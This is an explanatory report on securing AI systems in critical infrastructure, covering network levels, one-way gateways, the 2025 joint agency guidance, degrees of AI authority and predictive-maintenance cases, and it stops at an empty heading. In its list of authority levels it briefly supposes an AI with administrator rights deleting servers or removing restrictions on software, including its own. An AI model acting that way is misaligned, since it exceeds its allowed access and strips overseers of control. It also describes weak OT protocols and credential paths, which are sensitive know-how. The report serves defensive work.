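# Securing AI systems in critical national infrastructure: access rights, separation from control systems and the limits of AI in operation

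## How infrastructure is controlled and where AI is used

Critical national infrastructure means the services whose loss would injure people or halt ordinary life: electricity, water, gas, transport, communications and the data centres that support them. An infrastructure operator is the company or public body that runs one of these services. All of these services rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or change a physical process. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finds OT in each of the sixteen sectors that the United States counts as critical, from dams to financial services.

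Engineers have used statistical forecasts and automatic control in infrastructure for many years, and they are now adding newer kinds of AI, including language models and software agents. The harm an AI system could do to a water supply or a power station depends on where it connects and which inputs the equipment there accepts, so this section first describes how a plant is wired.

### One measurement up, one command down

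The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a small working copy of a modern water purification plant, built for security research. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yoong, Palleti and colleagues, 2020) describes its six stages, which include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis and together produce up to five gallons of drinking water a minute. The fourth stage has a tank that receives filtered water from the third, and a sensor labelled LIT-401 measures how full the tank is.

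That reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls valves, pumps or switches by fixed logic. According to *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017), each stage of SWaT has its own pair of PLCs, running hundreds of lines of code, and every PLC can read every sensor value. The logic stops the pump that fills the tank when the water reaches the high mark, then restarts the pump and opens a valve when the water falls to the low mark.

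A sensor, controller and pump together form a control loop. In many loops, the controller acts to hold a value such as pressure or temperature at a target, called the setpoint. Control is closed-loop when the system's output changes the process without a person acting in between and the result feeds back as the next measurement. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

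The reading also goes to a supervisory system, the software control-room staff use to monitor and direct many controllers. Assets spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and transmission lines, usually use a type called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A single site such as a power station usually has a distributed control system, which must exchange data with the grid's SCADA system so that generation matches demand. In one SCADA layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. The readings available to staff there, and to any software that uses the data on their screens, are therefore slightly out of date.

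The reading then goes to the historian, a database that stores time-stamped process measurements. SWaT's historian logs the tank level along with the other readings, and researchers have published several days of its data, including days on which they attacked the plant. Most AI projects in infrastructure start from records like these. A copy of the reading can also pass from the historian to the office network, where planners and maintenance engineers use it.

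Commands travel back down the same path. Suppose a planner in a water company's office asks the control room to keep a tank fuller before a hot weekend. An operator enters a higher target on a screen, and the supervisory system sends the new setpoint to the PLC. The PLC then runs the pump for longer, and the level sensor reports the effect. Nobody has commanded the pump directly. Unless an engineer has written a limit into its code, the PLC will apply a mistaken setpoint in the same way as a correct one, so the right to change a setpoint matters nearly as much as the right to switch the pump.

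### The Purdue levels and the buffer zone

Engineers sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels that goes back to work by Williams in 1994. The tank sensor and the pump are at Level 0 and the PLC is at Level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory system for one process, and Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Nasby (2019) notes in a workshop handout on SCADA architecture that the original model stopped at Level 4 because its designers did not anticipate applications outside the company.

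The buffer zone, or DMZ (demilitarised zone), is a network between Levels 3 and 4 through which all traffic between the office and control networks must pass. According to a design guide by the network equipment maker Cisco, it gives the two sides a place "where data and service can be shared". Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 computer can never connect directly to Levels 2, 1 or 0. In a sample policy from a set of teaching notes, *Purdue Model*, the historian may copy its data out to the buffer zone, and Level 3 machines may fetch software patches from a server there. The firewall refuses every connection that starts in the office network, including direct database queries. Some sites also install a one-way gateway, hardware that lets data leave and physically prevents anything from returning.

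An AI model in the office network of such a plant works on a copy of the data and has no route to the pump. However, O'Reilly's *Architecture and Communication in an Industrial Control System* warns that layered diagrams of this kind simplify reality and draw divisions that are not always so clear. Cloud services fit these diagrams least well, since an engineer can connect them to devices at any level, as Nasby also points out. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that needs an internet connection to function, so a controller of this kind is connected to the outside world even though the diagram places it at Level 1.

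### Safety, security and the system that shuts the plant down

Safety and security are separate goals in this field. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, reserves "safety" for the prevention of physical harm to people and property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems from attack. A valve that sticks and floods a pump hall is a safety failure even though there is no attacker, while the theft of a plant's wiring diagrams is a security failure even if nobody is hurt. With AI, the same wrong output can be either kind of failure. A model may recommend a dangerous setpoint because a sensor has drifted or because an intruder has altered the sensor's readings. Better testing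 helps much more with drift than with tampering.

Many plants with hazardous processes have a safety instrumented system as a last line of defence. It uses its own sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed threshold, for example, the system might cut the fuel supply, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically apart from the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data, which gives staff more information but reduces that separation.

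SWaT relies on protective rules inside its PLCs. These rules are useful, but anyone who can reprogram a PLC can remove them. An infrastructure operator that plans to give AI access to a process therefore needs to know which of its limits are enforced by the controller and which by independent equipment.

Security and safety sometimes conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous in a control room during an emergency. Stouffer and colleagues write that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

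### Why office security does not transfer

Operational technology (OT) equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers. An office technician can restart a faulty server or install a patch overnight, whereas a plant may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and test every change first. Older controllers often lack the memory and computing power for encryption, logging or even password protection.

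Infrastructure control also has strict time limits. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, limits the end-to-end transfer time of certain protection messages to 3 milliseconds. A language model that takes one second to answer is more than 300 times too slow for that work.

The weakness that matters most for AI is in the protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages. Many plants still use old protocols designed for reliability, on the assumption that anyone on the network belonged there. These protocols lack authentication, so a device cannot check who sent a command. In many plants, an intruder who reaches the control network can impersonate a device, issue commands or alter messages in transit without detection, according to *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, Help Net Security's account of guidance that CISA published in February 2026.

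Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed infrastructure operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food to learn why so few use them. Operators often cited cost, since upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some feared that cryptographic signatures would make slow devices exceed the 3-millisecond limit. Others worried that an expired digital certificate would cause equipment to drop a critical safety message. These fears are reasonable. Given them and the long life of the equipment, WaterISAC, the water sector's security body, estimates in *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) that the industry will be working around insecure protocols "for decades".

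Office systems use account permissions to limit what a program can do, but on an old control network a program may need no permission beyond the ability to send a message. Access then has to be restricted at the network's boundary, because the devices cannot restrict it themselves.

A failed control system can injure people, damage the environment or destroy machinery that takes a long time to replace, while a failed office system delays business. The harm can also spread to other infrastructure. Stouffer and colleagues describe how losing a microwave link in a grid's SCADA system could take a large generating unit offline, unbalance the grid and cause a wide blackout. The blackout could then disrupt the water plants, refineries and pipelines that need the power.

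### Kinds of AI and where they sit

"AI" covers several techniques, and what each takes in and puts out says more about its risks than the label does.

A statistical model takes a small set of measurements and applies a formula that an analyst chose. It produces an estimate, such as tomorrow's water demand given the forecast temperature, often with a margin of error.

A machine-learning model also turns data into a prediction or a category, but it learns the relationship between them from examples. Yoong and colleagues trained decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, to judge whether combinations of sensor and pump states in SWaT were normal. They started from rules implied by the plant's design, such as "if the tank is above this level, the pump should be on". The trees detected relevant attacks with high accuracy and no false alarms, but the trial covered only two such rules.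 The group chose design rules because a model that learns from plant records alone can miss rare but legitimate behaviour, and rare conditions are when control-room staff most need a reliable answer.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation first. It takes in the current state of a process and a score for how well the process is running, and outputs an action, such as a new setpoint. Of the techniques described so far, it is the best suited to running a process.

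A large language model takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation is harmless in a draft report but can cause problems when operating a plant. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance, lists deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) among the sector's needs.

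An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. For example, it can query a database, change a file or send a command to another system. What it can do depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them.

CISA and its partners place established and potential uses of AI on the Purdue levels as follows.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI |
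|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, control-room screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
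| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to control-room staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Language models and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and office data, including threat detection |

Predictive machine learning is the main kind of AI used at Levels 0 to 3, while language models are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In all the uses in the table except the small models inside controllers, people make any changes to the process.

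*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that power grids, factories and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and gives no count of such projects. Firm numbers are scarce. A survey in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) found that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. This suggests that interest is well ahead of deployment, though two security vendors were among the survey's sponsors and it leaves out AI that helps to run the process.

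### Five degrees of authority

An AI system's authority, rather than its type or Purdue level, determines how much damage the system can do. There are five degrees of authority.

- Reads. The AI receives process data and returns an estimate, such as when a pump bearing will wear out. It cannot send anything to the plant. The main exposure is the data itself, since network diagrams and control logic help an attacker to plan.
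- Advises. The AI recommends an action to control-room staff, who carry it out themselves or ignore it. A wrong recommendation does harm only if somebody believes it.
- Requests. The AI writes the change, for example a new setpoint, and submits it to a person or a program that can refuse. Safety now rests on how good that check is.
- Controls. The AI changes the process in a closed loop. Staff can watch and intervene, but on a fast process the limits in the PLC and the safety instrumented system will act before they do.
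- Administers. The AI holds administrator permissions over the computers themselves, and can delete a server, alter an account or rewrite a firewall rule. It can stop a service without ever touching a setpoint, and it may be able to remove the restrictions on other software, including its own.

The usual rule for choosing among them is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The network and the accounts determine the actual degree of access, whatever the project plan calls it. For example, a company might install an advisory model on a Level 2 workstation that can write to PLCs. If those PLCs accept commands from any sender, and the model's software can send messages on that network, the company has given the model the authority to control.

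## Joint guidance from nine security agencies on when to use AI in operational technology

Before a company chooses how much authority to give an AI system, it has to decide whether the job needs AI. In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published joint guidance on that decision. Three of the nine agencies are from the United States (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and the others are one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

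Under the guidance's four principles, infrastructure operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it defines an "AI-enabled OT system" as any OT system or network with at least one AI component. A pumping station full of old equipment therefore qualifies if one of its controllers has a built-in model. The American Hospital Association (2025) pointed out that hospitals too could use the guidance for energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

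### Five questions to answer before installing AI

The agencies' recommendations can be summarised as five questions for a company to answer in order. Suppose a water company wants a machine-learning model to choose its pump pressures overnight.

The company should first ask whether an established technology would do. It should write down what it needs, such as enough pressure at the highest houses for the least electricity, and compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. A timetable of setpoints might be enough, or an ordinary controller with a pressure sensor at the far end of the network. Staff already know how such equipment fails and how to repair it, whereas AI usually adds complexity, which CISA counts as a risk in itself. The NSA (2025) advises companies in its summary to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, so a close result should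 favour the older technology.

The next consideration is how much harm a failure could cause. The agencies define AI risk as the probability that adding AI will cause a harmful event, combined with the size of the harm. For example, too much water pressure could burst an old main, and too little could leave a fire crew without water. A table in the guidance matches ten kinds of risk with their effects on a plant, including some that are easy to overlook. A model can become less accurate after engineers alter the process it learned from. False alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract staff from real problems. Recovery from a fault takes longer if nobody can explain the model's output. The agencies give no method for estimating the probabilities, and a new model has little operating history, so the company will probably have to judge the risk mostly by its possible consequences.

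The company must also be able to maintain the system, including the extra hardware and software and the security for new connections. Staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment without it, so they need practice. The agencies suggest training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Building a model in-house gives a company full control over its design but requires specialists. Many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have "threadbare security budgets" and no dedicated security staff, according to Utility Dive. These providers may have to turn down a model that works well because they could not maintain it.

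CISA and its partners want senior leaders involved, along with OT, IT and AI specialists, the cybersecurity team and the vendor, with each party's role defined in advance. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," they write, but they do not explain how to divide that responsibility when several companies share it. If a model raises the pressure in a water main and the main bursts, the fault could lie with the vendor, the contractor who connected the model or the water company. The law firm Pillsbury lists liability among the practical questions that the guidance leaves unanswered, and adds that fault will be hard to establish when nobody can reconstruct the AI's decision. A company therefore needs to divide responsibility in its contracts and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the AI did.

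Finally, the agencies advise companies to set thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI control, for example when the quality of the AI's output falls below a required level. The water company might go back to its timetable of setpoints whenever pressure at any monitored point leaves a fixed band. In their concept note for NIST, Sheh and Stanley suggest watching for another trigger, conditions outside the range over which engineers have verified the model. On a night hotter than any in the training data, this trigger could act before the output was visibly wrong.

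Thresholds also have to allow for how rare real faults are. Suppose a model checks 1,000 sections of pipe each night and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If one section is leaking, staff receive about ten false alarms along with the true one, and a system that returned to the timetable at every alarm would hardly ever run. A manual fallback also needs people. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

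### Systems that recommend and systems that control

How strict the safeguards need to be depends on what the AI can change. CISA and its partners distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through the same review as any engineer's proposal, but a problem in an active system can escalate before staff notice it. The agencies advise companies to limit active control without a person in the loop. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person has to step in, such as when the process crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different reading.

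The overnight model is passive if it displays a suggested pressure on a screen and active if it writes the setpoint to the supervisory system, even though its accuracy is the same. These categories are coarse, because a model that submits changes for approval is passive only as long as somebody really examines them. The distinction also concerns only control of the physical process, so it does not settle what an agent with administrator permissions may do to the plant's servers. Separate guidance on agents addressed that subject in 2026.

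Eight months before the joint guidance, some suppliers of control systems proposed a firmer "bright line": generative AI must never control a high-consequence system autonomously. It may support a person, the "command broker", who makes the final decision. The International Society of Automation published the suppliers' briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), in support of research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the North American grid reliability body NERC. The working group included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, but the briefing is not an official position of the society. The nine agencies come close to the suppliers' rule when they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions, but they set no general rule for control.

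The suppliers base their rule on determinism. In the 1990s, engineers who were replacing analogue circuits in nuclear plants with digital equipment found that the new software was too large for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. For certain systems whose failure would have extremely severe consequences, engineers later enclosed the digital device within a simpler logic-based one that they could test completely. The suppliers argue that machine learning can be deterministic and that engineers can mostly verify it, but that generative AI is far too complex to verify with current methods.

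This rule is easier for a buyer to apply than the agencies' more general advice, but determinism is a weak test of safety. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input even when that output is wrong, and a model that keeps learning may respond differently next month. The engineers' older solution, an independent and fully tested limit, protects against both kinds of AI. For the water company, a relief valve on the main may matter more than whether the model is generative.

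### What to demand from vendors

A company can acquire AI without deciding to, because vendors now build models into their devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency. CISA and its partners expect later devices to help engineer and modify control. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes work at Idaho National Laboratory to compare the AI that vendors put into SCADA and other grid software. The Internet Security Alliance (2026) reports one presenter's view that energy companies are connecting equipment and introducing AI faster than they can establish consistent controls.

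A purchase contract is often the best way to influence equipment makers. According to the suppliers' briefing, sector regulators can usually bind infrastructure operators but not the companies that supply them. The joint guidance recommends that buyers ask for the following.

- Explicit details of every AI feature in the product and what it does.
- A software bill of materials (SBOM), which is an inventory of the components in a program, with information on where the AI models run.
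- Notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices might not cover this, since a bad recommendation need not involve a security flaw.
- A data policy that states whether the vendor may train models on plant data, where it stores the data and how it encrypts them.
- The ability to run on the company's own premises, or at least without a permanent link to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
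- A way to switch AI features off, under the infrastructure operator's control.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps a company find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects its equipment. However, the agencies note that an SBOM's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a complete one might reveal little about a model's training data or the conditions in which it fails. The off switch is useful only if the device still does its basic job with the AI disabled, and the company should test this before it needs the switch.

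Local operation removes one route into the plant and protects against an outage at the vendor, but the company then has to get updates some other way. Pillsbury expects future contracts to focus more on control over features, limits on data use and timely notice of changes. Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large supplier. A utility that cannot get an off switch for the AI could still choose a pump controller without it.

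### Which plant data to protect most

CISA and its partners give special attention to two kinds of plant data. Engineering configuration data describe how the plant works and include network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic, schematics, operating sequences and safety information. Ephemeral data are process measurements such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow.

Engineering data have what the agencies call "enduring value", because plants change slowly. A wiring diagram stolen this year may still be accurate in a decade. It could show an intruder which controller runs a pump and which safety device would have to fail before the pump caused damage. A single old tank-level reading is far less useful to an attacker, but months of flow data can reveal a site's pattern of activity. A model trained on such measurements may also retain statistical traces of them after the company has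 deleted the originals.

The agencies advise companies to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models where possible, especially models on public cloud systems. A company should know where a supplier stores its training data, who can read or change it, and whether a foreign government could compel the supplier to act against the company's interests. The agencies also prefer designs that push selected data out of the plant over designs that let the AI connect to the plant's systems to retrieve it. Security teams should log outgoing data and inspect the prompts staff send to language models.

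Hosting the model on site solves only part of the problem. Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, warns in comments reported by SecurityBrief that local language models often contain sensitive data and could give attackers a roadmap. This leaves the plant's engineers with a difficult trade-off, because a fault-finding assistant is most useful when it has the diagrams and control logic that the agencies most want to protect. One compromise is to apply least privilege to documents, giving the assistant the drawings for the pump under repair but not those for the whole site.

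### The order of testing

The agencies recommend moving an AI system towards the live plant in stages. Engineers begin on equipment built for testing, where a rough simulation lets them change the model and rerun it quickly. Virtualised controllers, which are software copies of the real ones, can speed up this work when engineers do not need to model the physical effects.

As the system matures, engineers test it on more realistic equipment outside the live plant. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, for example, they connect a real controller to a simulated process. The simulation sends sensor signals to the controller, which sends its commands back to the simulation instead of to a pump. Once the results are good enough, engineers move the system into production for further testing.

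Each stage can reveal different faults. A simulation of the pipe network might show that the overnight model lets the pressure fall when two large customers draw water together. A hardware test could show that the real controller rejects the model's messages or receives them too late. Neither would reveal a mistake in the simulation, such as treating a valve that sticks as one that moves freely. A cautious company would therefore begin the production stage by recording the model's outputs without acting on them.

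CISA and its partners also tell companies to ask vendors what they tested and whether the results depend on a particular operating system version or protocol. They warn against exposing production data in test environments. This makes realistic testing harder, particularly as dangerous conditions are rare and the records may contain few examples of them. The agencies also recommend refining models continuously with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment, so a company has to budget for testing throughout a model's life. They do not say how much testing is enough at any stage.

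### Voluntary advice with few numbers

The agencies describe all actions under the guidance as voluntary, and it creates no new legal duties. The US power grid has mandatory security standards, known as NERC CIP, but according to Energy Central they contain nothing for or against AI because nearly all of them were written before generative AI became important. They still apply to the grid systems that a company might connect to AI.

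The guidance also gives few numerical thresholds. Its main figures, such as a target of 25% less downtime, come from a fictional example about generator maintenance. It sets no acceptable rate of false alarms and no minimum testing period. The agencies had good reason to leave these out, since they were writing for every sector and a limit that is safe in one plant could be dangerous in another. But this means the managers who want an AI project may also set the standard it has to meet.

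CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires. They refer readers to three general documents on securing AI from ETSI, a European standards body, and leave open whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for OT. They thank BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing. Most of the named companies sell security or network products, and none is a major maker of industrial controllers, although those makers would have to act on much of the advice on embedded AI.

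The guidance is not binding, but Sam Maesschalck, an OT engineer at the training company Immersive Labs, says in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* (Dunn, 2025) that it gives engineers "something concrete to point to" when they resist unsafe or rushed adoption. Many small water companies have no such engineer to benefit from it. Maesschalck also identifies obstacles that come before any AI project, including devices that cannot supply enough data and plants without an inventory of their equipment. Dunn adds that the agencies do not address the shortage of money for OT security. Demain, who is more pessimistic, told Professional Security that the industry is far from able to secure AI in office systems, "let alone OT".

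*Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, has asked CISA to issue a binding directive on OT owned by federal agencies, after attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. The directive would not cover privately owned utilities. Many of the devices affected by the attacks had default passwords or none, or should never have been on the internet. A utility with devices like these should secure them before it considers AI. The coalition's later paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of AI security policy.

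Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI safeguards are affordable now but will become more expensive with delay, and could become prohibitively costly once AI is embedded in essential services. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s, which have exposed those utilities to cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports the agencies' advice to consider simpler technology first, because a company can decline a new AI system more easily than it can remove one its staff depend on.

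The joint guidance lists no revision after its first version. In September 2026 NIST released a draft fourth revision of the OT security guide by Stouffer and colleagues, with comments due by 30 November. NIST's summary of the changes includes new material on water systems and more advice on keeping track of equipment, but does not mention AI. The equipment advice would help with the missing inventories that Maesschalck describes. NIST's planned profile on AI in critical infrastructure is more directly relevant. In their April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" and ask infrastructure operators to point out gaps in existing advice. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile since then.

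## Predictive maintenance with read-only access

AI used for predictive maintenance needs only read access. Infrastructure companies traditionally service machines at fixed intervals or repair them after they break. In predictive maintenance, engineers use measurements such as temperature and vibration to judge when a particular machine will need work. Agarwal, Joe and colleagues write in *Data Architecture and Analytics Requirements for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2022) that the older methods have kept American nuclear plants running reliably but at high cost. They studied the cooling-water pumps at the Salem nuclear plant on the Delaware River.

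In the joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC (the Australian Cyber Security Centre) give a fictional example of this kind of use. A company wants to cut generator downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to get 30 days' warning of failures. The model needs past sensor readings and repair records. Data collection must stay within 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare enough not to tire the staff.

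The example includes only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost more, especially if the company has cut back its routine inspections because it trusts the model.

### A monitoring centre for 26 reactors

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) runs a system of this kind. *Development of Artificial Intelligence Monitoring & Diagnosis (AIMD) System* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company began with a pilot on 300 machines and extended it to about 12,000 turbines, pumps, transformers and other machines at 26 reactors. By 2024, KHNP's monitoring centre had six staff and monitored 12,387 machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Detecting Nuclear Power Plant Anomalies with AI and Holding Countermeasure Meetings*. KHNP told the newspaper that the system had prevented 14 major equipment failures in the previous year.

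*Development of RCPs Predictive Diagnosis System* (Ye and Kim, 2024) describes a design for monitoring the pumps that circulate coolant through a reactor. Each plant already had one system for vibration and another for values such as temperature and pressure, but the two did not share data. In the new design, both send their readings to a server that converts them to a common format. A database stores the converted readings and passes them to the diagnostic models, and staff see the diagnosis on a separate display.

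One model flags operating values that do not fit the pump's normal behaviour, and another applies rules written by experts. Two more check the vibration signal for patterns typical of particular defects. Neither KHNP paper mentions a one-way gateway, so the papers do not establish that the link is physically read-only.

The figure of 14 prevented failures is encouraging but hard to check, because a machine repaired early might have kept running anyway. The newspaper gives no count of false warnings or missed failures. Ontario Power Generation (2022), a Canadian utility, reports more than 100 avoided failures and $11 million in avoided costs from monitoring 2,300 machines, but it also leaves out false warnings and missed failures. Neither company states its results as a percentage of downtime, so their figures cannot confirm that the 25% target is realistic. KHNP evidently considers the results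 good enough to continue, since it introduced a version for a pumped-storage hydroelectric plant in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power Introduces 'AI Doctor'*.

### From the sensor to the work order

In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies recommend a route for plant data. For the generator, with a model in the office network, the route would work as follows.

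1. Sensors on the generator measure the temperature and vibration of a bearing.
2. The historian in the control network stores the readings. At Salem it records most pump measurements once a minute, though staff log the pumps' inlet pressure only every 12 hours.
3. A one-way gateway sends a copy of the records to a second historian in the buffer zone.
4. The model logs in to the second historian and requests the readings it needs. It has no account on the first.
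5. The model compares the readings with the generator's usual behaviour and estimates the chance of failure within 30 days.
6. An engineer reviews the warning and, if it looks sound, opens a work order. A technician then inspects the bearing.

The model's output therefore affects the plant through the staff who act on it. They have a chance to catch errors, but a read-only model can still influence the machinery.

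At an Ontario Power Generation station, a hydrogen cooling system was leaking, and the station would have had to shut down for repairs if the leak passed a set limit. Staff had been calculating the leak rate by hand from pressure gauges. The monitoring team replaced this with a continuous estimate and a forecast, which gave a low probability of reaching the limit before the next planned shutdown, and the station kept running. The software changed nothing in the plant, but a bad forecast could have led staff to leave a dangerous leak unrepaired.

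### How a one-way gateway works

A one-way gateway, or data diode, usually sends data as light through an optical fibre. The sending side has a transmitter, and the receiving side has a receiver but no working transmitter to send anything back.

Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a data diode from about $70 of parts. They used two converters that turn electrical network signals into light, and an optical splitter. The splitter sends one copy of the light to the receiving converter and another back to the sending converter's input, because that converter will not transmit unless it detects an incoming signal. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

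A firewall can also be set to let data out and refuse everything else, but it enforces that rule in software. An intruder can change the rule by exploiting a software flaw, and an engineer can change it by mistake. *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), from ASD's ACSC, describes a firewall managed from the office network with an office administrator's account. Anyone who takes over that account can open a path into the plant. A gateway has no transmitter for sending data into the plant, so a stolen password or a software flaw cannot open that path.

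This protection has several drawbacks. In an ordinary network connection, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends whatever is missing. A one-way gateway cannot carry acknowledgements back to the sender. Many industrial protocols stop working without them, so the gateway needs software on each side to imitate the device on the other, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains. The plant's historian receives a reply from the software on its own side, whether or not the data reached the other side.

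Data can therefore disappear without the sender noticing. When Story and den Besten tested a simple program called netcat, only 93.89% of its transfers succeeded, so about one in 16 failed. Almost all losses in their tests happened because the receiving program processed the data too slowly, and they often came in clusters. Two other programs were unreliable with default settings but worked reliably after adjustment. These tests involved large, fast transfers, whereas a historian that sends one reading a minute puts much less strain on the receiver. But a cluster of losses could still remove the few minutes in which a bearing began to vibrate. Numbering the records would let the receiving side detect a gap, and staff at the plant could then resend the missing records.

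Nobody can repair the plant's equipment remotely through the gateway either, so if the historian's software fails, someone on site has to fix it. Updates for equipment inside the plant need a separate route, such as a USB drive, which Story and den Besten call cumbersome and insecure. The model is easier to update because it runs in the office network.

A one-way gateway also conflicts with the joint guidance's suggestion to show the AI's performance on existing control-room screens. A model beyond the gateway cannot send anything to those screens, so the control room would need a separate display connected to the office network.

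Price has probably limited the use of these devices. Some commercial models cost more than $100,000, and Story and den Besten report that they are used mainly in nuclear plants and in government networks that handle classified information. Their own device uses cheap parts, which suggests that the hardware need not be the main expense, but a utility would still need reliable software and someone to maintain it.

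### Push, broker and pull designs

A company that cannot afford a one-way gateway can still limit the routes into its plant. The most important choice is which side starts the connection.

| Design | Who starts the connection | Path left into the control network |
|---|---|---|
| Push through a one-way gateway | The plant | None through this link |
| Push through a firewall | The plant | Replies to connections the plant has opened, and any flaw in the firewall |
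| Broker | The outside user or program, to an intermediary in the buffer zone | None if the intermediary only holds copies; a controlled path if it can pass connections on |
| Pull | The outside user or program, directly to the plant | A permanently open entrance and a login that works from outside |

In a pull design, the maintenance model logs in to the plant's historian whenever it needs data. Engineers can request a new measurement without changing anything at the plant, but the firewall must accept incoming connections and the model's computer must store a password for the historian. An intruder who takes over that computer gets the password and an allowed connection through the firewall. Even if the account can only read data, the intruder can look for flaws in the historian itself and perhaps use it to reach other equipment.

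This is why the agencies prefer push designs, in which the plant's own systems control what is sent and the firewall can block every connection that begins outside. An ordinary firewall still lets in replies through connections the plant has opened. A compromised server could send a malicious reply that exploits a flaw in the plant's software, although this is harder than logging in.

A broker suits users whose questions change often. The second historian in the buffer zone is a simple broker that engineers can query freely without touching the original. Other brokers pass a live connection through to a machine in the plant, usually so a vendor can repair it. NCSC accepts this arrangement for remote support but wants the company to keep the broker updated and use modern login methods. A company should check which kind it is buying, because only a broker that holds copies keeps outside users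 away from the plant's systems.

For the generator, pushing readings through a one-way gateway to a copy that engineers can query combines the strengths of both designs. The main disadvantage is that someone at the plant must change the export whenever the model needs a new measurement.

### Connections that bypass the gateway

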